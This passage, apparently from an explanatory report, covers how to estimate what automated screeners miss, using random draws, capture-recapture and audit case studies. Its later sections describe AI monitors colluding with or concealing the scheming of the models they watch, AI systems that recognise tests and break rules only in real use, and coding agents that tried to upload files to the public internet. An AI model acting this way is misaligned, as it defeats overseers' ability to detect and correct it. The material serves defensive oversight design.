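| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three versions, safety is highest when the software escalates far fewer than all actions. Escalating more lets the reviewer catch some dangerous actions that the software would have allowed, but checking the harmless ones leaves the reviewer more tired when the next dangerous one arrives.

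This result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, and Turan does not present it as a finding about real people. A reviewer whose accuracy fell more slowly might do best by reviewing everything. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, who missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

If an office can hold cases for a few hours, its reviewers can start with the riskiest, so that adding less risky cases at the end of the day doesn't tire them before they judge the important ones. But the office should spread randomly drawn cases evenly through the day, because sorting them by score would put them all at the end, when reviewers are least likely to recognise a violation.

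Overload can also be deliberate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as a failure to guard against.

An office can place test violations at random points in the day and record how many cases the reviewer has already handled. A few months of results will show roughly how many cases its reviewers can handle before they start to miss more violations. Ten reviewers working five days a week must each do 40 reviews a day to complete 2,000 a week. If they recognise 85% of violations in their first 30 cases and 40% in the next ten, stopping at 30 would reduce the total to 1,500 reviews a week, and the office would lose the violations that tired reviewers still catch. It would do better to add breaks or move reviewers to other work for part of the day, then use the test cases to check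 whether the last ten reviews improve.

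## Measuring what the screener misses

Adding test violations to the queue shows how well reviewers judge the cases they open. The office also needs to know how many violations reviewers never see because the screener passed them. In the running example the screener misses 100 of these a week, but the office has no list of them and has to estimate the number.

### Why flagged cases cannot reveal misses

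If the office reviewed only flagged cases, every violation it knew about would be one the screener had caught. The flag probability would therefore appear to be 100%, even if the screener caught only one violation in ten.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients who test positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above a set level, so there is little information about cancer in men below it. One review of 112 studies of medical tests in major journals found verification bias in 54% of them, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

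In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that works if some patients who tested negative had the definitive test anyway. Researchers calculate what share of those patients have the disease and assume the same share among the patients who tested negative and had no definitive test, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* explains.

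The correction makes a large difference in the running example. Each week reviewers find 400 violations among the flagged cases and, on average, 0.41 among the random draws. Using these raw counts gives a flag probability of 400/400.41, or 99.9%. But the office draws only one in 246 passed cases, so each violation it draws represents 246 violations among the passed cases. That makes 100 misses a week and a flag probability of 400/500, or 80%.

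The correction assumes that the checked negatives are typical of the rest. In medicine they often aren't, because doctors tend to order further tests for patients with other signs of disease. Checking a random sample of negatives solves this problem, but not the problem of small numbers. The full title of the PSA paper says that the corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. In the running example, finding one more violation in a year raises that year's estimate by 246.

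Computer scientists call a closely related problem selective labels, a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and co-authors. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates it with software that predicts whether defendants will miss their trial. Courts can observe this only for defendants a judge released. The judge may also have relied on something missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaved at the hearing. If so, the defendants who stayed in jail may have been riskier than released defendants with identical records, in which case the software will underestimate their risk.

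A screening office can make the same mistake when its staff open passed cases because something looks wrong. Suppose that in a year the random draws find 21 violations among the passed cases and tip-offs lead reviewers to 30 more. If the office multiplied all 51 by 246, it would estimate 241 misses a week instead of about 99. It should keep the tip-offs out of the sample and count each of those violations once.

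### How retraining can make a screener worse

An office usually retrains its screener on the cases its reviewers have judged, most of which the screener chose. Suppose an office can review 1,000 claims a year and receives equal numbers of travel and medical claims, and 2% of each type are violations. In the first year, it arbitrarily reviews 600 travel claims and 400 medical claims, and finds 12 travel violations and 8 medical violations.

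If the office divides the next year's reviews in proportion to those finds, it will again review 600 travel claims and 400 medical claims and find 12 and 8 violations, which will seem to confirm that travel claims are worse. If it instead moves all its reviews to travel claims, it will find 20 violations there and none in medical claims, and medical violations could triple without changing its records.

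Dividing the number of violations found by the number of reviews would show that both categories have the same violation rate, but only while the office still reviews some of each. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that when investigators always choose the insurance claims with the highest predicted risk, the model's estimates may never converge on the truth, however many claims it learns from. One alternative it considers is to pick claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk.

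Some offices may also treat every passed case as clean when they retrain. In the running example, that would add 100 mislabeled violations a week to the training data, and the next version of the screener would score similar cases even lower. Strategic subjects make this worse because they shift their behavior towards whatever the screener passes.

Statistical corrections for unrepresentative training data generally require every case to have some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people never choose to look at the cases that seem obvious to them. Drawing passed cases at random for review gives every case that chance. The office should include these draws in the training data and weight each one by 246, the number of passed cases it represents.

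### Estimating the number of misses

Most weeks, the 400 random draws contain no violations. If a share *p* of passed cases are violations, the chance that *n* draws include none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* draws with no violations, the office can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate among passed cases is at most about 3/*n*.

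| Draws without a find | Highest plausible violation rate | Highest plausible number of misses a week |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (one week) | 0.75% | 738 |
| 1,600 (four weeks) | 0.19% | 185 |
| 5,200 (one quarter) | 0.058% | 57 |
| 20,800 (one year) | 0.014% | 14 |

If reviewers find no missed violations in one week, that is weak evidence that the screener misses few. There could still be 738 misses, in which case the screener would be catching only about a third of violations.

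Over a year, the office can expect about 21 finds in its 20,800 draws. Multiplying 21 by 246 and dividing by 52 weeks gives an estimate of 99 misses a week. The number of finds varies by chance. If the long-run average were 13 finds a year, the chance of getting 21 or more would be 2.5%, and if it were 32.1, the chance of getting 21 or fewer would also be 2.5%. Using these averages as limits gives a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 152 misses a week. With 400 violations flagged each week, that puts the screener's catch rate between 72% and 87%.

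Halving the width of this interval would take about four times as many random draws, and the extra draws would replace reviews of flagged cases, which find far more violations. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If they miss a larger share of violations in the random draws than among the flagged cases, the true catch rate is lower than the estimate.

An office that samples some groups more heavily than others must weight each false claim it finds by the inverse of the share of that group it sampled. In the earlier stratified example, the office drew 119 of the 4,000 large claims and 281 of the 94,400 small ones. Each false large claim in that sample therefore represents about 34, and each false small claim about 336.

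### Telling evasion from better compliance

Suppose half the violators learn to commit violations that the screener flags only 5% of the time. The screener then misses about 238 of their 250 violations a week and 50 of the other 250, so total misses rise from 100 a week to about 290.

Finds among flagged cases fall by nearly half, which the office could mistake for better compliance, but the random draws show which has happened.

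| | Before | Half the violators comply | Half the violators evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged a week | 400 | 200 | 213 |
| Violations missed a week | 100 | 50 | 288 |
| Expected finds in a quarter's random draws | 5.3 | 2.6 | 15.2 |

The office could set an alarm for ten or more finds in a quarter. Chance alone would trigger it in about 4% of ordinary quarters, and it would detect this amount of evasion 94% of the time. An alarm for five or more finds in four weeks would respond sooner, but would detect the change in only half of four-week periods. If only a tenth of violators learned to evade the screener, the quarterly alarm would go off only about 20% of the time.

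### Sampling discarded documents and quiet transactions

Lawyers use the same kind of sample when a court case requires them to hand over relevant documents from a large archive. Software sorts the documents, and the lawyers read a random sample of those it discards. They call this an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

A low elusion rate can be misleading. Suppose the software selects 3,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others, and lawyers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discards. The elusion rate is only 0.2%, but 0.2% of 900,000 is 1,800 documents, so the software found only about 63% of the relevant ones. Because the sample contained only three relevant documents, the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 89%. In the running example, the elusion rate is 0.1%, so a manager could truthfully report that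 99.9% of passed cases are clean even though the screener misses a fifth of all violations.

Banks use below-threshold testing to check the rules that decide which transactions their staff investigate. Analysts look at a sample of transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert. If many turn out to be suspicious, the bank should lower the threshold.

This is a good way to set a threshold but not to count misses. If the office in the running example reviewed the 400 cases just below its cut, it might find as many as 40 violations but learn nothing about the other 60 or more among the remaining 98,000 passed cases. The test can also look reassuring because criminals stay far below the threshold, and a bank that relied on it might then raise the threshold.

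### Random tax audits in the United States

The US tax agency, the IRS, audits a random sample of taxpayers through its National Research Program (NRP). It uses the results to estimate the tax gap (the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time) and to update the formulas that select people for ordinary audits.

Random audits are unpopular with the people audited. After a congressional hearing in 1995, the IRS came under pressure to end an earlier version of the programme, which then stopped for several years. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a set of proposals from an independent office within the IRS, reports that the agency could not update its formulas as a result. This probably led to more pointless audits of honest taxpayers and less audit revenue.

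The IRS restarted random audits as the National Research Program (NRP), beginning with about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024). The sample ranged from 12,500 to 14,200 returns a year from 2006 to 2015, then fell to 3,400 for 2016. It was 4,000 for 2021, and officials expected it to stay at that level.

The random part of the sample is smaller still. The IRS first used AI models to choose half of the sample for tax year 2019, and has used them for the whole sample since tax year 2020. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns using a method that gave every return a chance of selection, and chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to lead to large tax changes. All else being equal, a sample of 1,500 has a margin of error about three times as wide as one of 14,200. The number of sampled returns claiming the earned income tax credit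 has fallen from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. IRS officials are exploring ways to fill the gaps with results from ordinary audits, but those audits cover taxpayers the agency already suspected.

Reviewer error adds more uncertainty. The IRS statistically adjusts for violations that its examiners miss, which raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. By that estimate, examiners detect only about half of the underreported tax. In a pilot with taxpayers whose income was above $30 million, specialists generally found different problems than the usual examiners did. GAO warns that the adjustment may not capture problems that the usual examiners generally miss.

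The estimates are also out of date. The latest, for tax year 2022, puts the gap at $696 billion before late payments and enforcement. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that it relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, adjusted to match how people filed in 2022. If taxpayers have found new ways to evade tax since then, the estimate will not fully reflect them. The IRS listed an update for autumn 2025 as delayed, and it had still not appeared in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. Meanwhile, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

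The National Taxpayer Advocate accepts that random audits are useful but says they turn taxpayers into "guinea pigs". It recommends compensating people whose audits result in no changes. It also suggests that Congress consider waiving any tax and penalties resulting from a random audit, except in cases of fraud, partly because taxpayers might then be more open with auditors. A screening office could adopt the first proposal fairly cheaply, since it draws only 400 cases a week. The second would weaken deterrence unless the office could reliably tell deliberate violations from mistakes.

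### Combining measurement with enforcement

The IRS has traditionally kept its random audits separate from its targeted ones. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much exists across the population. They replayed National Research Program (NRP) audits from 2006 to 2014, letting each selection method choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Every method chose at random for the first two years. After that, a model predicted how much unpaid tax each audit would find.

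Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted risk and draws at random within each group, taking more from the riskier groups. Because it records every return's chance of selection, it can weight the results to give an unbiased estimate for the whole population. In the table, bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied between repeated runs.

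| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Measurement reduced the tax found only slightly here. Adaptive bin sampling found 93% as much as choosing only the highest predictions, and the difference could be due to chance. But its estimates varied widely. Their typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with about 10% for the method in the second row, which used the model's predictions to estimate the total.

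Henderson and colleagues still regard the biased estimates as unacceptable for many public purposes. Random error tends to average out over several years, while bias may not, and an agency cannot know how large the bias is without a random sample for comparison. Their replay also leaves out strategic behaviour, because taxpayers in old records cannot respond to a new audit policy. Real taxpayers could learn which returns the model rates as low risk and adjust their own to match, and the model would be slow to detect this if the agency audited few of those returns.

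Kim and co-authors studied a similar choice in customs inspection, where the goods and the methods of fraud keep changing. In their simulations with real import records, using some inspections on shipments the software classified with low confidence eventually worked better than inspecting only the most likely frauds. These inspections improve the software, but they can't replace random draws for counting misses, because a fraudulent shipment that the software confidently rates as clean won't be among the uncertain cases.

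### Using the screener's scores to sharpen the estimate

The office has only 400 random labels a week but a score for every case. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two without assuming that the scores are accurate. The formula, as given in *PERRY* (2025), amounts to

estimated rate = average score of all passed cases + average of (label − score) in the random draws

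where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean case, and the score is the predicted probability of a violation. The second term corrects the first. Suppose the scores imply 60 violations a week among the passed cases. They would then predict about 12.7 finds in a year of random draws. Reviewers actually find 21, which is 8.3 more, and scaling that up to all passed cases adds 39 a week. The corrected estimate is 99.

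If subjects learn to fool the screener, the scores become less accurate, but the correction grows to match. Poor scores can make the confidence interval wider than the random labels alone would give. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting the weight given to the scores.

The method helps most when scores and labels are closely related. With many unlabelled cases, the width of the interval is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between scores and labels, so a correlation of 0.87 would halve it. For rare misses, the gain is usually tiny. Suppose a second model could pick out 1% of the passed cases, 984 a week, that contained half of the misses. Even with a model that good, the interval would shrink by only about 1%, because 95% of the cases it picked out would be clean.

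The office would do better to use the second model before it draws the sample. If it took 40 of its 400 draws from the 984 suspicious cases and 360 from the rest, and weighted the results accordingly, the interval would be about 23% narrower. If subjects learned to stay out of the suspicious group, the estimate would remain unbiased and the interval would be only about 5% wider than with simple random draws.

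### Guarantees that depend on the past

Conformal prediction is the best-known family of methods designed to guarantee an error rate for cases that nobody has reviewed yet. Suppose the office has a representative sample of 99 past violations and sets its threshold at the tenth-lowest of their scores. If the next violation comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold and passing.

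The guarantee needs no assumptions about how the screener works, but it requires new violations to resemble old ones. If half the violators switch to a kind that passes 95% of the time, the miss rate rises from 10% to 52.5%. The sample must also include violations that the screener missed in the past, in the right proportion. If all 99 violations in the sample came from flagged cases, the 10% miss rate would apply only to violations like those.

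*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a similar guarantee for AI models that judge which of two answers is better. Its system estimates how confident a model is in each judgement, accepts the confident ones and escalates the others to a stronger model. The user sets the minimum rate at which accepted judgements must agree with human judgements. On one set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases, even when it used much cheaper models.

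Agreement is a poor target for a screening office because violations are rare. A system that passed every case in the running example would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.5% of the time. An office that wants this kind of guarantee should apply it to the share of violations caught. It would still have to assume that future cases will be like the ones used to set the confidence level, and strategic subjects have an incentive to make them different.

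An estimate from fresh random draws does not need that assumption, because the draws come from the same cases the estimate describes. But it does not predict next month's misses. Even within a year, an average can hide a recent change. If the screener missed 100 cases a week for three quarters and 290 a week in the last, the average would be about 147, still within the 62 to 152 interval the office would calculate in an ordinary year.

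The office should therefore report the latest quarter alongside the full year, although a quarter with five finds gives a wide interval of 31 to 221 misses a week. An AI agent's behaviour can change on the day its developer releases a new model. Draws from the old model's work then no longer represent what the agent does, so the office has to restart the count.

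## Checking a screener that may share the subject's faults

Screeners are often connected to the subjects they check, which we have ignored so far. A factory may choose and pay the firm that checks its emissions. An AI model may screen the work of a copy of itself and overlook whatever the copy overlooked. A screener may also be an AI system with its own goals, and pass certain violations because they serve those goals. In each case, the screener can do well on ordinary violations and still pass the ones its own subject commits.

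### What is left when the screener never flags

If the screener never flags a subject's violations, *s* is zero and the detection probability, *d* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*], falls to the detection floor, *d* × *r*. This floor holds only if the screener can't influence the draw or the review. The table assumes that reviewers normally recognise 70% of violations, but only 5% if all they see is a misleading summary.

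| Situation | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| Screener works as intended (*s* = 0.8) | 56% |
| Screener never flags the violation | 0.28% |
| It also writes the summary that reviewers read | 0.02% |
| It also chooses the "random" draws | 0 |

A screener that chooses which cases humans review can pick clean ones, and if it also prepares the files, it can leave out the step that broke the rules. If reviewers recognize only 5% of the violations they are shown, the chance that a sample of 400 cases exposes a campaign of 500 violations falls from 76% to 10%.

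The office therefore needs someone else to run the draw, using the record-then-draw procedure described earlier, and reviewers need to open the original records. The screener must finish scoring before the draw so that it cannot treat the drawn cases differently.

The office would easily notice if the screener stopped flagging altogether, and could then move all 2,000 reviews to random draws. A screener that still flags most subjects and passes only a few is harder to notice.

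### When the factory pays its own auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which was supposed to measure the plant's pollution three times a year and report the readings to the regulator. The regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. But plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

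Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform over two years. This experiment ran alongside the one on factory inspections described earlier. It covered 473 plants, of which about half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
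- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later;
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, which showed how false the auditors' reports there were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. A reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a very low one, and auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 19% in that range.

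Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued under the reform. Auditors still put 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' checks.

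Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit.

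The average fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the average fall to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings are genuine.

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Random assignment without repeat measurements would probably have achieved less, because an auditor could still have taken the fee and invented the readings. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over time if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

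An office that lets subjects supply their own screening software has the same problem as Gujarat's regulator, because a supplier that flags too many of its customers' cases will lose customers. The office can instead choose the supplier, pay it from the office's own budget and redo a random share of its decisions.

Deterring a supplier is easier than deterring a subject, because a supplier makes many decisions. Audit teams in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team that falsified all 15 reports would face a 96% chance of at least one check. In the running example, a supplier that deliberately passed 500 violations in a week would face an 87% chance that the random draws included at least one of them, even though each subject's chance of being drawn is only 0.41%.

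Even a screener supplied in good faith misses some violations, so finding one missed violation does not prove bad faith. The contract should penalise the supplier if the miss rate estimated from the random draws is well above the rate it promised. It should not pay the supplier for each flag, since that would reward false alarms.

### Instruments on the inspected state's premises

Nuclear inspectors sometimes have to rely on equipment that the inspected party could influence. Modern plants are so automated that inspectors need instruments built into the production line, and sharing them with the plant's operator saves money and reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation. In *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, Tolk and Zendel (2009) describe the IAEA's requirements for sharing equipment. They note that people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the agency's data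 or equipment, and that without proper protection the only valid answer is "I don't know".

The IAEA relies on authentication for protection. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) defines authentication as the whole process of verifying that a system is secure and that its data reflect what happened at the plant. Before the IAEA approves an instrument, experts look for weaknesses, assuming that the adversary is the operator, backed by its government. Tolk and Zendel assume that the adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and can probably get a copy to practise on.

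The IAEA then seals the equipment. The operator can open it only with an inspector present, and the IAEA must approve and install every software update. The instrument digitally signs its data as close to the sensor as possible, so that any later change is detectable. In at least one installation, the signed data travel over the host country's network. Inspectors also check the seals and protective casings, partly at random.

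The IAEA also withholds its readings until the operator has declared its figures. Every measurement has some error, and an operator who saw the readings first could adjust its declaration to exploit the errors.

These measures are much cheaper at the design stage. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant whose builders left long sensor cables unprotected, so workers later had to fit several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit. If someone compromises a critical part, the IAEA cannot draw independent conclusions from that equipment's data.

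A company that runs an AI agent may also run the agent's monitoring software on its own computers. An outside inspector could adopt most of the IAEA's rules. The system would sign each log entry as it records it. The inspector would confirm that the monitor in use is the version that passed evaluation, and the company could not update it without approval. The company would file its incident report before seeing the monitor's findings.

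Authentication confirms that the screener is the one the inspector tested and that its inputs are genuine. It does not show that the screener is good at finding violations.

### Software that selects surveillance images

Nuclear safeguards inspectors have recently begun to use screeners. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, and most surveillance footage is routine. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, also review footage from the EU plants they safeguard.

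The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. It can reduce the events inspectors must examine closely from 700 in six months to 11. Euratom was rolling it out across the EU in May 2026.

The IAEA has been more cautious. Its *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2025) reports that AI was already helping to review surveillance footage, but cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state is complying. The agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) lists AI tools for analysing verification data among 17 top-priority capabilities for which it still needs outside support. Researchers are also trying out general models that can search images from a text description. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes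 a demonstration of one such toolkit at a training exercise.

Inspectors train the Euratom tool themselves, which makes it independent of the plants in one important respect. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* that each camera and area of interest gets its own small classifier on top of a general vision model. A badly trained classifier therefore affects only one view, though a weakness in the general model could affect many views.

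The Joint Research Centre, which developed the tool, says it still finds everything that matters. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues tested it with the inspectorates. But inspectors presumably have few recordings of real diversions, so tests can more easily show that the tool finds routine movements of material than that it would find a disguised one.

Randomly checking the discarded events would help, although small samples prove little. If inspectors reviewed 50 of the 689 discarded events and found nothing relevant, about 40 relevant ones could still be among the rest. Inspectors used to go through all 700, so they could do so again for a few cameras chosen at random after the tool has made its selection.

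### When the screener resembles the subject

An AI screener can be free of commercial pressure and still share the subject's blind spots. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 risky situations and misjudges 100 of them, committing a violation each time. A screener that also misjudges 10% of situations, but independently of the agent, would pass about ten of the 100 violations, while one that misjudges the same situations as the agent would pass all 100. Both screeners judge about 90% of the situations correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish them. In practice, a copy of the agent would probably catch some of the violations, because judging an action is a different task from choosing one, but the office would have to measure how many.

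Goals are harder to test for than blind spots. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which evaluators initially think an AI system is as likely to be misaligned as not. If a misaligned system would break the rules in 1% of tasks, both in tests and in real use, then passing 1,000 tests reduces the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned system can recognise tests, it will pass them all and break the rules only in real use, so the odds stay even however many tests it passes.

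Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved this way because the company had installed software that detected emissions tests. The behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to keep digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in the others.

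A screener that can distinguish test violations from real ones could flag every test and still pass real violations. Reviewing a random sample of the real cases it has passed avoids this problem, because nothing marks the sampled cases when the screener makes its decision.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI uses its own models to monitor its internal coding agents, which also run on its models. In March 2026 the monitor mentioned earlier, which covers 99.9% of these agents' traffic, ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and all its actions, and the more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Out of tens of millions of sessions, it had escalated about 1,000. It had found agents trying to upload files to the public internet, among other things, but no real sabotage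 or scheming.

In the public discussion, one commenter objected that if the newest model began scheming, a monitor built on the same model might deliberately fail to report it. A researcher working on the monitoring agreed that OpenAI needs to watch for and measure collusion, but said that several monitors check every session, including some that use older models. The researcher still thought the most powerful models should do most of the monitoring, partly because the main fault OpenAI had seen was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it.

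The reply is reasonable for that fault. A monitor's task is to report violations, so eagerness to complete the task would not necessarily stop it from reporting them. But OpenAI learns about its agents' faults largely from the monitors, and a monitor that was concealing something would leave the same record as one that had nothing to report.

Older models offer some independence because they cannot have inherited a fault that first arose in the newest model's training, though they may share faults that come from similar data or methods. They are also less capable, so they may miss things the newest model would catch. A small version of the newest model is a poorer choice because developers often train such models on the larger model's outputs, which can pass on its faults. Evaluations in 2026 found that newer models were generally becoming harder to monitor and more often suspected they were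 being tested.

### What agreement with employees' reports shows

OpenAI also reported that its monitor had flagged everything that employees had independently reported, along with behaviour they had not. This is encouraging, and there is a standard way to work out how encouraging. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then making a second catch and counting how many carry a mark. The method is called capture-recapture. If one source finds *n*₁ violations, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both lists, the estimated total is

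*n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*

In the running example, the screener flags 400 violations a week. Suppose members of the public report 20 violations, 16 of which the screener had flagged. The estimated total is 400 × 20/16, or 500, so the screener misses about 100.

If the screener had flagged all 20, *m* would equal *n*₂ and the formula would give a total of 400, with no misses. That is too optimistic, if only because a screener that misses some violations could still catch all 20 by chance. If the reports are a random sample of all violations, then with 20 matches out of 20 we can be 95% confident that the screener catches at least 86% of violations. With five out of five, that lower bound is only 55%, and with 50 out of 50 it is 94%.

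The larger problem is the assumption that the two sources are independent, meaning that employees are as likely to report a violation the screener misses as one it catches. But employees mostly notice conspicuous behaviour, such as a deleted file or a strange message, which the screener is also likely to catch. Both can miss a subtle violation, even if they have nothing in common, because some violations are harder to spot than others.

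Anthropic's study of auto mode, described earlier, shows how large the error can be, because the true number of dangerous commands was known. The classifier had blocked 137 (96%) of the 143 commands that testers caught. Capture-recapture would therefore estimate that the classifier missed about 41 dangerous commands, when it actually missed 116.

The same dependence probably affects OpenAI's comparison. The agreement is good evidence that the monitor catches the kinds of behaviour that employees notice, but weak evidence about behaviour that nobody notices. The monitor could be deliberately passing well-hidden violations and the agreement would be the same. Another commenter made a similar point, calling employees' reports a low bar. The researcher replied that testing the monitor against deliberate attempts to evade it was a high priority.

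The office can also underestimate its screener if people report a violation only when they see that the screener has not dealt with it, because misses will then make up a larger share of the reports than of all violations.

Random draws avoid the independence assumption (see the section on measuring misses), but they require a lot of reading when violations are this rare. Suppose there were 20 million sessions and the monitor missed 1,000 violations, as many as it escalated. One session in 20,000 would contain a miss, so people would have to read about 60,000 randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one. If they read 3,000 and found nothing, there could still be about 20,000 misses. A company in this position would do better to take most of its draws from sessions in which the agent could have done serious damage.

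### Adding a second screener

Using a second screener is a way to look for misses with less human review. It also scores every case, and people review a sample of the cases where the two screeners disagree. The disagreements useful for finding misses are those where the original screener passed the case and the second one flagged it.

Suppose the office buys a second screener that is as accurate as the original but makes independent mistakes. It flags 80 of the 100 violations the original missed and about 1,180 (1.2%) of the clean cases the original passed. That makes 1,260 disagreements, of which one in 16 is a violation. The table compares reviewing 400 of these cases with reviewing 400 drawn at random, assuming reviewers recognise every violation.

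| Situation | Found in 400 disagreements | Found in 400 random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Second screener flags 80 of the 100 misses | 25 | 0.4 |
| Second screener flags 5 of the 100 misses | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| All 500 violators evade both screeners | 0 | 2 |

A second screener with independent mistakes finds about 60 times as many misses as random draws do. Most of that advantage disappears if the two screeners share blind spots, and all of it disappears if subjects learn to pass both.

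The office can test for shared blind spots before buying a second screener by giving both screeners the same 100 varied test violations. If each misses 20 and their mistakes are independent, they should both miss about four of the same violations. If they share 15 misses, the second screener adds little. A different supplier, different training data or a different kind of evidence, such as bank records instead of the text of a claim, should make overlap less likely. But the test cannot rule out that a screener behaves differently on test cases than on real ones.

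The office can review disagreements without cutting its random draws. If the two screeners are independent, violations make up about one in 16 of the cases that only the original flagged, the same rate as among those that only the second flagged. The office can therefore move some reviews from the first group to the second and find about as many violations as before. It also learns what the original screener has been missing, which it can use in retraining.

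If reviewers find few violations among the disagreements, the original screener may be missing very little, or both screeners may be missing the same ones. The office needs its random draws to tell these cases apart, so it should keep all 400.
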